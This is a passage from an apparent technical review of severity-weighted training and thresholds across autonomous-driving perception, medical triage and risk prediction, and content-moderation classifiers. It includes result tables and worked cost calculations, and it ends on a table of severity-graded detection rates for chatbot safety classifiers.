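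The same algebra suggests why the loss alone achieved so little. For an image that contains an aircraft, the risk term multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw score by 1 + kp, where p is the detector's output. With k = 1, the gradient grows by 50% when the detector outputs 0.5 but by only 5% when it outputs 0.05. Like the safety-adapted pedestrian loss, the risk term helps least with objects that the detector confidently misses.

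### Safety rules as a training reward

Corso and colleagues could calculate risks for every state because a few numbers describe the aircraft's situation. Street traffic takes too many numbers to describe, so Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) run the full simulation and score what happens in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They use the CARLA driving simulator, a camera-based detector called PIX2SEQ, and a hand-written controller that brakes and accelerates but doesn't steer.

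The scores come from a "rulebook", a formal list of safety rules that normally ranks them by importance. Fan and colleagues set the ranking aside and add up four violation scores at each time step:

- for a collision, the square of the car's speed;
- for following too closely, the missing distance in metres;
- for braking without need, the deceleration;
- for failing to make progress, the shortfall in acceleration relative to a target.

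Squared speed is proportional to the energy of the impact, so it does measure severity, although it scores hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a truck. The relative weight of the rules is more arbitrary. One time step in contact at 10 m/s adds 100, and one step of needless braking at 5 m/s² adds 5, so the step in contact counts 20 times as much. Measuring speed in km/h would multiply the collision score by 13 and leave the braking score unchanged. Ranking the rules would have avoided this dependence on units, but a reward has to be a single number.

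In each training run, the car drives for 100 steps of a tenth of a second. If a wrong detection triggers a violation, the algorithm replaces it with the correct answer and rewards that answer with the violation score summed from that moment to the end of the run. A wrong detection that causes no violation gets zero reward. Although the method uses reinforcement learning, the result resembles weighted cross-entropy, with each error weighted by its severity in the simulator. The advantage is that neither the simulator nor the controller has to be differentiable, because training doesn't need to calculate how a small change in the detector's output would alter the drive.

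Fan and colleagues trained one detector on this reward, one on a reward for accurate boxes and labels, and one on a mixture of the two. They trained all three in clear weather and tested them on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. Lower scores are better.

| Training reward | Collision score, clear | Total score, clear | Collision score, fog | Total score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
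| Safety rules only | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

Training on the rules did best in both conditions without making the car overcautious. The score for needless braking fell from 2.0 to 0 in clear weather and from 2.4 to 0 in fog. The detector also became better at detecting the objects the rules cover, those ahead in the car's own lane. In clear weather its accuracy on them was 0.84, compared with 0.54 when it was trained with the accuracy reward.

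The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report error bars or the number of test drives. In fog, the collision scores for the first two rows differ by 256, which is what a single time step in contact at 16 metres per second would add. If the scores are totals rather than averages, one crash could explain the difference. The detector trained for accuracy also did badly in fog on objects outside the lane, with an accuracy of 0.05 compared with 0.60 for the mixture. It seems to have performed poorly in fog in general, so severity may not explain the difference between the models.

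### Letting the driving reward reach perception

Many newer systems combine perception and planning in one network, so a collision penalty can flow back through the planner and change the perception layers. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using a simulated robot that navigates a crowd with lidar. The robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object, so the penalty is ten times larger for a person.

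They first trained perception on labelled data, then trained the whole robot in three ways. In the first, the driving reward and the labels both updated the perception layers. In the second, they blocked the reward from updating those layers, which continued to learn from the labels only. In the third, they froze the perception layers.

| Final training of perception | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Share of path more than 0.5 m from everyone |
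|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and driving reward | 94.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Labels only | 94.9% | 0.3% | 88.2% |
| Frozen | 95.1% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

The differences in collisions are too small to mean much without error bars. In a second, more open environment, no version hit anyone, and success rates ranged from 99.8% to 100%. The extra distance from people appeared in both environments, at roughly two percentage points, so the reward probably had a small effect on behaviour. This is the closest the closed-loop literature comes to a controlled test of consequence-based training for perception, and the versions performed almost equally.

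Other recent systems do not train perception on the reward. *PerlAD* (2026) trains perception on detection and mapping, freezes it, and trains only the later stages on simulated rewards. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) does the same and supports the choice with an analysis of collisions by two driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in a photorealistic simulator. In about 96% of the collisions, the network had detected the vehicle it hit. A vehicle counted as detected if the network detected it in at least half of the relevant frames, so late detection may still have contributed, but raising the threshold to 70% lowered the share only to about 90%.

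Perception errors alone can make a system unsafe. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), all 54 CARLA scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe when a learned module replaced it. A team should make this comparison before it trains perception on risk, because a better detector won't improve safety if the planner doesn't use its output.

Seyam and colleagues changed the planner's training data instead. They built a fast copy of each network's planning stage, searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make the planner crash, and calculated a safe escape from each where possible. They discarded the 15% of manoeuvres with no escape, for the same reason that an unavoidable collision gets a low sampling weight. The table shows collision rates after training on 50 such scenes mixed with ordinary driving.

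| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Well-chosen data made a large difference for planners, as it did for the aircraft detectors. The most useful scenes were those in which the particular planner being trained was about to make an avoidable mistake. The scripted hazards show that adding just any dangerous scenes is not enough.

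### When the controller changes

Those results also show that the benefit of a risk-based training set depends strongly on the system it was built for. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when it was trained on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 when it was trained on SparseDrive's.

In the aircraft example, suppose engineers upgrade the controller so that it climbs at 16 metres per second. With 10 seconds left, the sampling weight rises from 40 to 70, because an immediate climb now removes the risk completely. With 20 seconds left, it falls from 30 to 0, because delaying the climb no longer adds risk. Training a detector with the old weights would therefore put too little emphasis on the 10-second case and too much on the 20-second case.

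Smaller changes, such as how often the car updates its plan, also matter. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) examines models that predict a vehicle's path and are trained by passing errors back through a simulated drive. Such a model had the fewest collisions when the car replanned at the same rate as in training. The paper's alternative also trains in closed loop but doesn't pass errors back from one time step to the next. It cut collisions by up to 35% compared with conventional training, and it improved as the car replanned more often.

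The ranking of trained prediction models can depend on the planner that uses them. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) paired several models that predict other road users' movements with two planners in 50 simulated scenes. A simple planner followed only the most likely prediction, while a more cautious one kept backup plans for the others. A crude rule that extrapolates current motion matched the best learned model's overall score with the simple planner but came last with the cautious one. Given the other road users' actual future movements, the simple planner still crashed in 12% of scenes and the cautious one in 2%.

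*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the car's current planner to work out, during driving, which parts of the scene matter. The method inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's picture of the road and notes where one would change the car's action. The car then examines only those places, and the detections its current action depends on, at high resolution. The places change with the car's speed and path, and there are none during an emergency stop because no object could make the car brake harder. On three driving data sets, the method chose the same action as full high-resolution perception in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It needs no severity weights in training, so the detector need not be retrained when the planner changes. However, it treats every change of action as equally important, regardless of how much harm could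 result.

### Errors that persist and hazards nobody modelled

The aircraft error model draws each miss independently given the state, but real misses can persist from frame to frame, as with the No Entry signs on the taxiway. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error rate. They therefore simulate perception errors with separate settings for how much of the time the car fails to see an object and how long each gap lasts.

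Misses that persist across frames can greatly change a risk weight. Suppose that the aircraft has five frames left in which a detection would still prevent a collision, and that the detector misses 62% of aircraft, as the baseline did on its test images. If misses are independent, missing the first frame leads to a collision only if the detector also misses the next four, which has a probability of 0.62⁴, or about 0.15. If the cause of the first miss lasts for all five frames, the probability is 1, so an error model that assumes independence would understate the first frame's risk weight almost sevenfold.

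Conditional value at risk compensates for some of this. At α = 0.8, the worst fifth of outcomes contains all the collisions, and the estimated risk rises from 0.15 to 0.74 of the full cost. But α applies in every state, including those where the error model was accurate, and the pendulum results show that too much pessimism hurts performance. Corso and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes errors depend only on the current state, so it doesn't suit perception systems that combine evidence from successive frames, as trackers do.

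Training also makes the error model out of date, because it is meant to change which errors the detector makes. A team could refit the model to the new detector and recalculate the risks, but Corso and colleagues did not test such a cycle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* illustrates how a mismatch can affect safety. Its method corrects perception errors during the drive, using a model of those errors built from data. It made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the researchers traced the 12 failures to errors outside the model.

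Finally, a simulator can penalize only the harms that someone has programmed. The aircraft encounters involve two aircraft on straight courses, so the simulator does not penalize a climb into the path of a third. Seyam and colleagues' scenes contain one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. In Fan and colleagues' rulebook, an object counts only when it is ahead in the car's lane. In clear weather, their rule-trained detector was less accurate on all other objects than the detector trained for accuracy (0.58 against 0.66). Those other objects include a child on the pavement, whom the car may need to detect before the child steps into the road.

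## Patient-data studies of medical triage and risk prediction

Medical researchers rarely have a simulator that shows the consequences of a missed diagnosis, but they have large sets of patient records. For some decisions they also have an agreed level of risk above which doctors treat, and that threshold implies how harmful a missed case is relative to an unnecessary treatment. They can therefore compare changing the training with changing the threshold. Most of their experiments alter the training because an outcome is rare, not because it is severe. The results still apply to severity weights, because a weight has the same effect on a model whatever the reason for it.

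### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means the reverse. Under-triage mostly harms the patient who is misrated, by delaying their treatment. The harm from over-triage is spread across more people. The patient may have needless worry and tests, staff lose time, and other patients wait longer for a bed or a doctor. Hospitals can easily overlook these longer waits because nobody records them as triage errors.

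Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, give counts for both missed patients and false alarms. They used 135,470 adult visits to US emergency departments to predict which patients would go straight to intensive care or die in hospital. In their test set of 40,641 visits, 823 patients had one of these outcomes. A reference model that used only the standard five-level urgency score flagged 5,814 patients, including 409 of the 823. A deep neural network that instead used age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, symptoms and existing illnesses flagged 10,298, including 657 of the 823.

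The network therefore found 248 more critically ill patients and raised 4,236 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra patient found. At these operating points, the network is better only if under-triaging a critically ill patient is more than 17 times as bad as over-triaging someone else.

### Net benefit

Clinical researchers often make this comparison with a score called net benefit. It assumes that doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t:

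net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

The factor t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio. A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of a true positive. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 5 patients who need treatment among every 100 assessed, with no false positives.

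Net benefit ranks models in the same order as total cost. The braking detector described earlier had total costs of 75 at a threshold of 0.1 and 109 at 0.5. With the same cost ratio of 9, its net benefit is 0.042 at the first threshold and 0.038 at the second.

*Tailored Bayes* (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021) expresses the threshold formula in terms of treatment. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and H is the harm of treating someone who does not, the threshold is t = H/(H + B). B includes only the harm that treatment can prevent, which may be much less than the severity of the disease. A fatal disease with no effective treatment would have a B near zero, so severity alone would be a poor guide to the threshold.

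A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the plot usually includes two more lines, one for treating everyone and one for treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. If a model's curve falls below either line at some threshold, using the model is worse than having no model at that threshold.

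### Rebalancing a model of ovarian cancer

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the common practice of balancing the classes before training. Their data came from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 658 of them (20%). A model could help decide which women to refer to a specialist cancer surgeon. The predictors were age, tumour size and the number of small growths projecting inside the tumour.

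They trained on 2,695 women, 518 with cancer, and tested on the other 674. They fitted logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large coefficients, to the original data and to three balanced versions, which made eight models. Undersampling removed records of women without cancer until the classes were equal. Oversampling duplicated records of women with cancer, and SMOTE created synthetic ones.

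The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on balanced data greatly overstated the risk. Their calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log odds of every prediction to make the predictions right on average, was between −1.32 and −1.50, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the models trained on the original data.

Theory predicts almost exactly this distortion for a class weight. The training set had 4.2 women without cancer for each woman with it, so balancing multiplies the odds by 4.2. The logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44, which would give an intercept of about −1.44.

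At a threshold of 0.5, the unpenalised model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% (the share of cancers it found) and a specificity of 96% (the share of women without cancer it correctly cleared). Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of women in the training data who had cancer, or balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5, raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%.

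These figures are enough to calculate net benefit. The test set contained 140 women with cancer and 534 without. The second row of the table uses the midpoint of each range, 72% and 76%.

| Women referred | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit if t = 0.5 | Net benefit if t = 0.192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, output above 0.5 | 43 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Original model above 0.192, or balanced model above 0.5 | 101 | 128 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
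| Everyone | 140 | 534 | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the last figure in the second row is (101 − 128 × 0.238)/674 = 0.10, because 0.192/0.808 is 0.238.

If missing a cancer is 4.2 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the correct threshold is 0.192 and the second row is best. Balancing the data and moving the threshold do equally well in that case. But a doctor who considers the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5. The original model then gives a small benefit, while the balanced model is worse than referring no one. Even the most favourable ends of the reported ranges, 75% and 78%, would give the balanced model a net benefit of −0.02.

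The published decision curves show the same problem over a wide range of thresholds, with the balanced models having a negative net benefit at 0.3 and above. An output of 0.3 from a balanced model corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, according to the correction formula for weighted outputs. A doctor who chose a threshold of 0.3 to accept 2.3 unnecessary referrals per cancer would actually accept about 10 among the women closest to the threshold.

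The researchers then simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome that affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Median calibration intercepts after balancing were −0.7 or lower when the outcome affected 30% of patients, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The predicted shifts are −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60.

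Refitting the intercept on the original data removed the average error in almost every case, but it could not fully correct the predictions that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling had made too extreme. Undersampling discarded so much data that, with 2,500 patients and an outcome affecting 1% of them, only about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without were left to estimate the effects of up to 24 predictors. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if balancing improves how well the model ranks patients by risk.

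The lack of such an improvement in the simulations is expected from their design. The researchers generated the outcomes from a logistic formula and fitted logistic models, so the models could learn the true probabilities, and in theory weights have no advantage in that situation. The ovarian data are a more demanding test in this respect, but they include only women who had surgery, and the results might differ for women whose doctors chose to wait.

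### Class weights and more flexible models

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested resampling and left class weights to future work. Random oversampling affects the total loss in essentially the same way as a class weight, so for logistic regression, a weight that balances the classes should raise the predicted risks by about as much as oversampling did.

Some medical researchers cite the findings on resampling as a reason to choose weights instead. *Predicting first falls among older adults with chronic conditions and polypharmacy* prefers weights partly because resampling can make models overestimate risk. The hospital monitoring paper *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* rejects oversampling because it would distort the base rate, yet weights the rare events 22 to 1. Weighting avoids creating synthetic patients or discarding data, but it also distorts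 the base rate.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model with a much larger weight, whose developers counted each person who died by suicide 124 times as heavily as each person who did not. An ideal model with that weight would output 0.5 for someone whose true risk was 1 in 125. The review cites the model's calibration curves as evidence of this distortion.

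*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of resampling data to correct class imbalance, using six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios. The algorithms included flexible models such as random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. No model trained on resampled data was better calibrated on average than the same algorithm trained on the original data.

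The results on ranking were more mixed. When 2% of patients had the outcome, all four methods improved the ranking of support vector machines and random forests but worsened that of XGBoost. After recalibration, the models' probabilities were similarly accurate overall. In a few cases, a recalibrated random forest or support vector machine trained on resampled data was slightly better calibrated than its counterpart trained on the original data. Balancing can therefore help some models, although developers could also try an algorithm that does not need it.

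Random forests trained on oversampled data stayed well calibrated when 20% of patients had the outcome. This agrees with the earlier finding that class weights barely change the outputs of fully grown trees.

Results on real patient data are similar. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained 15 models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing. Balancing typically lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It also raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080, which means the probabilities became less accurate.

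The one clear gain in ranking was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But precision averaged over all levels of recall fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The forest trained on the original data was also badly calibrated, with far too extreme predictions, so avoiding resampling doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

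Another of the 15 models may show the effect of class weights by accident. It predicted cardiovascular death, which affected about 3% of patients, and its calibration intercept was −3.30 even on the original data. Balancing the classes should produce an intercept of about −3.5. Oversampling barely changed the intercept, to −3.29. The original code may already have included balancing weights, which would have left oversampling nothing to balance. Andersen and colleagues don't discuss this result.

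Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, reached the same conclusion mathematically and with data from a large stroke trial. Correcting the outputs of a model trained on resampled data for the altered class balance generally improved calibration without worsening the ranking.

Despite this evidence, developers rarely check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 empirical studies of SMOTE methods, none of which reported a calibration measure. It also cites an evaluation of 1,566 models on four health databases, in which random over- and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC and caused models to overestimate risks.

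None of these studies used weights based on harm. A balancing weight depends only on how rare an outcome is, so it gives a rare minor complication more weight than a common fatal one. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily weighting by rarity can be confused with weighting by harm. Its model predicts death within 30 days of heart surgery from the records of 325 patients, 8% of whom died. The weights count each death about 11.5 times as heavily as each survival, only because deaths were rarer. The researchers describe this as penalising missed deaths more heavily, and then also tune the decision threshold to favour sensitivity.

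### Weighting the patients near the threshold

Karapanagiotis and colleagues make the best-supported medical case for taking the harm of errors into account during training. Their method, Tailored Bayes, gives extra weight to patients for whom the treatment decision is close, rather than to one class.

The method has two stages. An ordinary model first estimates each patient's risk. The second model then learns from the same kind of data, with each patient weighted by

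weight = e^(−λ × (estimated risk − t)²),

where t is the treatment threshold. The developers choose λ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on data held out from training. If λ is 0, every patient counts equally. With t = 0.15 and a λ of 10, chosen here for illustration, a patient with an estimated risk of 0.15 has a weight of 1, one at 0.35 has a weight of 0.67, and one at 0.65 has a weight of 0.08.

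Patients with the same characteristics have the same weight whether or not they died, so the ideal output is still the true probability, unlike with a class weight. A model too simple to fit every patient will be more accurate near the threshold and less accurate elsewhere.

In the first simulation, the true risk was x₂/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. The correct boundary was x₂ = x₁ at a threshold of 0.5 and x₂ = 0.43x₁ at 0.3. As in the earlier tilted-boundary example, moving the threshold could not change the slope of the ordinary logistic model's line, so the slope was wrong at 0.3. The tailored model's line was much closer to the correct one.

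In a second simulation, with curved boundaries, the researchers compared their tailored linear model with Bayesian additive regression trees, a more flexible model that can fit curves. The tailored model did as well or better when 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome. Tailoring could therefore still be useful, at least with that amount of data, even though the usual suggestion is to choose a more flexible model.

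Tailoring also helped in a third simulation, in which the researchers added mislabelled cases in a region of high true risk. Ordinary regression adjusted its whole boundary to fit them, but the tailored model gave them little weight when the threshold was low.

The main patient study predicted death within ten years of a breast cancer diagnosis. Its threshold came from practice at a Cambridge hospital, where doctors discuss chemotherapy if it would reduce the risk of death by 3 to 5 percentage points and recommend it if the reduction would be larger. The researchers assumed that chemotherapy reduces the risk by 22% of its original value. A reduction of 3 points then requires an original risk of 0.03/0.22, or about 14%, and a reduction of 5 points requires about 23%. Few of the safety analyses described earlier connect a number used in training so directly to a decision and its consequences.

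The researchers trained the models on 4,718 patients and tested them on another 3,810. Tailoring beat standard Bayesian logistic regression at most thresholds, including those relevant to chemotherapy. The largest gain, at a threshold of 0.15, equaled 3.6 more true positives per 1,000 patients (about 14 patients in the test set) with no increase in unnecessary treatments. Both models used the same cost-based threshold, which made the comparison fair in an important respect.

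The tailored model also gave much more weight to the number of affected lymph nodes than the other model did. The plausible ranges for that coefficient in the two models overlapped by only 3%, a difference that moving a threshold cannot produce.

The gain is still small, and its uncertainty is hard to judge. The error bars come from dividing the training data in five ways and testing each resulting model on the same patients, so they do not measure how much the result would vary with different patients. Tailoring also makes the model's coefficients less certain, because patients far from the threshold contribute less information.

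A second study used data from 9,031 British heart-valve patients. One guideline recommends a less invasive procedure when a patient's risk of dying from open surgery is above 10%, and another when it is above 20%. At the 10% threshold, tailoring outperformed both standard regression and EuroSCORE, an established risk score, but at 20% it outperformed only EuroSCORE. Tailoring also requires a new model for each threshold. Karapanagiotis and colleagues suggest fitting models for a range of plausible thresholds when no guideline sets one and the decision maker's preferences are hard to establish.

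Other researchers train on net benefit itself. Net benefit changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the decision threshold, and these jumps make it unsuitable for standard training. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) propose training on a smooth approximation.

At a single threshold of 0.15, net benefit is the same whether a model assigns a high-risk patient a predicted risk of 0.16 or 0.99, so the model's outputs may not be usable as probabilities for any other decision. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) reduces this problem by summing net benefit over several thresholds.

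### A cost setting for intensive care

In *A cost-sensitive multiclass machine learning framework for postoperative neurosurgical triage (Neuro-TACTIC)*, Naser, Fischer and colleagues (2026) present a model that assigns patients who have just had planned brain surgery to an ordinary ward, intermediate care or intensive care. A parameter, ζ, sets the priority of avoiding under-triage relative to saving staff time.

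The researchers combine two cost matrices according to ζ in a custom loss for XGBoost, so changing ζ means retraining the model. The study does not report comparing this method with applying the costs to an ordinary model after training, so it can't show whether using them in training helped.

The first matrix represents resources by the number of patients per nurse, which is ten on the ward, four in intermediate care and two in intensive care. The second is meant to represent harm, but its values come from how rare each outcome was. Of the 1,072 patients in the main data set, 133 had an event that required intensive care, 265 had only events that required intermediate care, and 674 had neither. If better surgery halved the number of intensive-care events, the penalty for missing one would roughly double, even though each event would be just as dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that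 these weights do not directly measure clinical severity.

The parameter ζ changed decisions as intended. At ζ = −5 the model sent almost everyone to the ward, and as ζ rose it moved patients first to intermediate care and then to intensive care. The researchers chose 0.975, around the point where further increases began to add a lot of over-triage but reduced under-triage only slightly. This rule relies on the shape of the trade-off curve and doesn't establish how many unnecessary intensive-care admissions are justified to prevent one missed emergency.

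Performance at that setting was weak. The F1 score for intensive care was 0.36 in the main data and 0.22 in a separate evaluation group. The average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.49 in the main data and 0.44 in the evaluation group. Sending every patient to the ward would score 0.49 and 0.53 on the same average, even though it would miss every emergency. The comparison mainly shows that this average is a poor measure for triage, but it also means that the scores give little evidence of a useful model.

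The evaluation group had only 81 patients, and 6 of them needed intensive care, so detecting one more or one fewer of those 6 would change sensitivity by 17 percentage points. All the patients in the main data set had gone to intensive care after surgery because their doctors already considered them high-risk. Naser and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and recommend at least 50 intensive-care events for a meaningful test.

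### Triage tools in use

Few studies measure what happens when staff use a triage model. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) does so in a large emergency department in Beijing. Nurses there assign patients to one of four levels, and patients at the two lower levels wait to see a doctor. The model flagged patients at those levels who might need the resuscitation room. The nurse then called a senior doctor, who decided what to do.

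The researchers randomly chose 30 of 60 days in March and April 2020 to use the model and left the other 30 without it. They counted a mis-triage as life-threatening when a patient assigned a lower triage level went to the resuscitation room within 24 hours. This happened to 110 of 8,839 patients (1.2%) without the model and 72 of 7,936 (0.9%) with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037).

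At the rate seen without the model, about 99 of the 7,936 patients would have been mis-triaged, so the model may have prevented about 27 mis-triages. Calls to senior doctors rose from 1,836 to 2,283, which is roughly 24 extra calls for each mis-triage prevented after adjusting for the smaller number of patients on the days with the model. A call does much less harm than a missed emergency, so the extra calls could easily be worthwhile, but the study did not measure how many patients the doctors then over-triaged.

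The evidence for the reduction is also fairly weak. The researchers assigned whole days to each group but apparently analysed patients as if they were independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Both months fell early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the staff knew when they were using the model.

The study compares using a model with using none, so it shows that a model trained on an artificial class balance can still be useful, but not which training loss is best. Liu and colleagues trained on all 7,382 known mis-triage cases and only 14,890 other patients, so mis-triage made up 33% of the training data, compared with about 1% of patients at the lower triage levels. By the correction formula, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a true risk of about 2%. This difference would matter if a doctor read the output as the patient's risk, but it need not matter if a hospital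 uses the output only to trigger a call and chooses the trigger level by experience.

Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of tools that patients use before they see a general practitioner. They found four. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

Much of that variation may come from definitions. The study with 2% under-triage counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The study with 17.2% counted every patient whom the tool rated as less urgent than a nurse did, 151 of 877. Only 21 of the 877 assessments (2.4%) met the study's definition of unsafe, and a review of those 21 found no case in which patient safety had been compromised. Accounting for severity in the metric thus reduced the same tool's apparent error rate by a factor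 of seven.

The pooled share of safe decisions across the four studies was 91%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, which is too wide for the average to be useful. None of the studies measured harm to patients directly. All four tools followed rules or decision trees written by people, and no machine learning system met the review's criteria, so these error rates provide no evidence about training losses.

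## Evidence from content moderation classifiers and platforms

A triage error mostly harms one patient, but when a content classifier misses a harmful post, the harm grows with the audience. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, gives the formula that Facebook used to think about this:

total impact = views of violating content × impact per view.

Views are easy to count, and a hateful post seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour. Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of analytics, wrote that the company could not numerically compare impact per view, a form of severity, across different kinds of harm and could only rank them by priority. For example, a nude image that a man posted as revenge on a former partner went ahead of an ordinary nude image in the removal queue. Like the grades in a hazard analysis, this ranking does not provide a training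 weight.

False alarms also hurt people. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes that they penalise harmless speech, including dialects and reclaimed language that classifiers misread, and discourage people from taking part. A classifier that misreads a dialect may wrongly flag the same speakers repeatedly.

Another difference is that one prediction can often lead to any of several actions. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove a post if they predict with near certainty that it breaks the rules, and they send less certain cases to human reviewers. Platforms can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people.

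### One score for three actions

Suppose a classifier gives each post a calibrated probability of breaking the rules. The platform sends a post to a reviewer if the probability is at least 0.1, demotes it if the probability is at least 0.4, and removes it automatically if the probability is at least 0.9. By the earlier threshold formula, a miss counts as 9 times as bad as a false alarm at the review threshold. At the removal threshold, it counts as only one ninth as bad as a false alarm, because a wrongful removal silences someone.

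Suppose the developers retrain the classifier with a class weight of 9 on violations but keep the same thresholds. The table shows the results for 10,000 invented posts, assuming an ideal model.

| True probability of a violation | Posts | Violations | Action with calibrated score | Weighted score | Action with weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | none | 0.16 | review |
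| 0.15 | 600 | 90 | review | 0.61 | demote |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | demote | 0.93 | remove |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | remove | 0.99 | remove |

The review queue grows from 600 posts to 9,000, and the share of them that break the rules falls from 15% to 2%. The platform demotes 510 harmless posts instead of 120. Automatic removals rise from 100 to 400, and wrongful removals from 5 to 125. The review threshold already reflected a cost ratio of 9, so adding the weight counts severity twice in review. For removals, the platform judged false alarms to be the worse error, but the weight treats missed violations as worse.

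Developers who know the weight can restore the original decisions by moving the thresholds to 0.5, 0.86 and 0.99. They could not do this if each harmful example had its own severity weight, because the score would then mix probability with severity. A platform that wants near-certainty before removing anything automatically could not get it from such a score.

A platform can instead account for severity when it chooses how to act on a post. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates a moderator that chooses among milder and harsher actions, each suited to a range of harmfulness. When proportionality had little weight, the moderator often chose actions unsuited to a post's harmfulness. As the weight increased, its actions fit better and it left more low-harm posts alone. This weight affects the choice of action, so changing it does not require retraining a classifier.

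### Severity grades as training labels

Researchers who train moderation classifiers on graded severity have mostly put the grades in the labels. For example, *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that checks what users ask chatbots and how the chatbots respond. The paper defines five severity levels, from 0 (safe) to 4, for each of 11 topics. The levels depend on seven properties of a response, such as how much practical instruction it gives and whether it targets one person or a whole group. For privacy invasion, general discussion is level 1 and instructions that someone could act on immediately are level 4.

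Annotators often disagreed about the levels. On a sample of 200 responses, each labelled by at least three annotators, agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 on a measure that penalises near misses less.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge queries and responses and to grade how severe the responses were. They used an ordinary loss throughout, so missing a level 4 response counted no more than missing a level 2 response. The table shows the share of harmful responses that several classifiers detected at each severity level.

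| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
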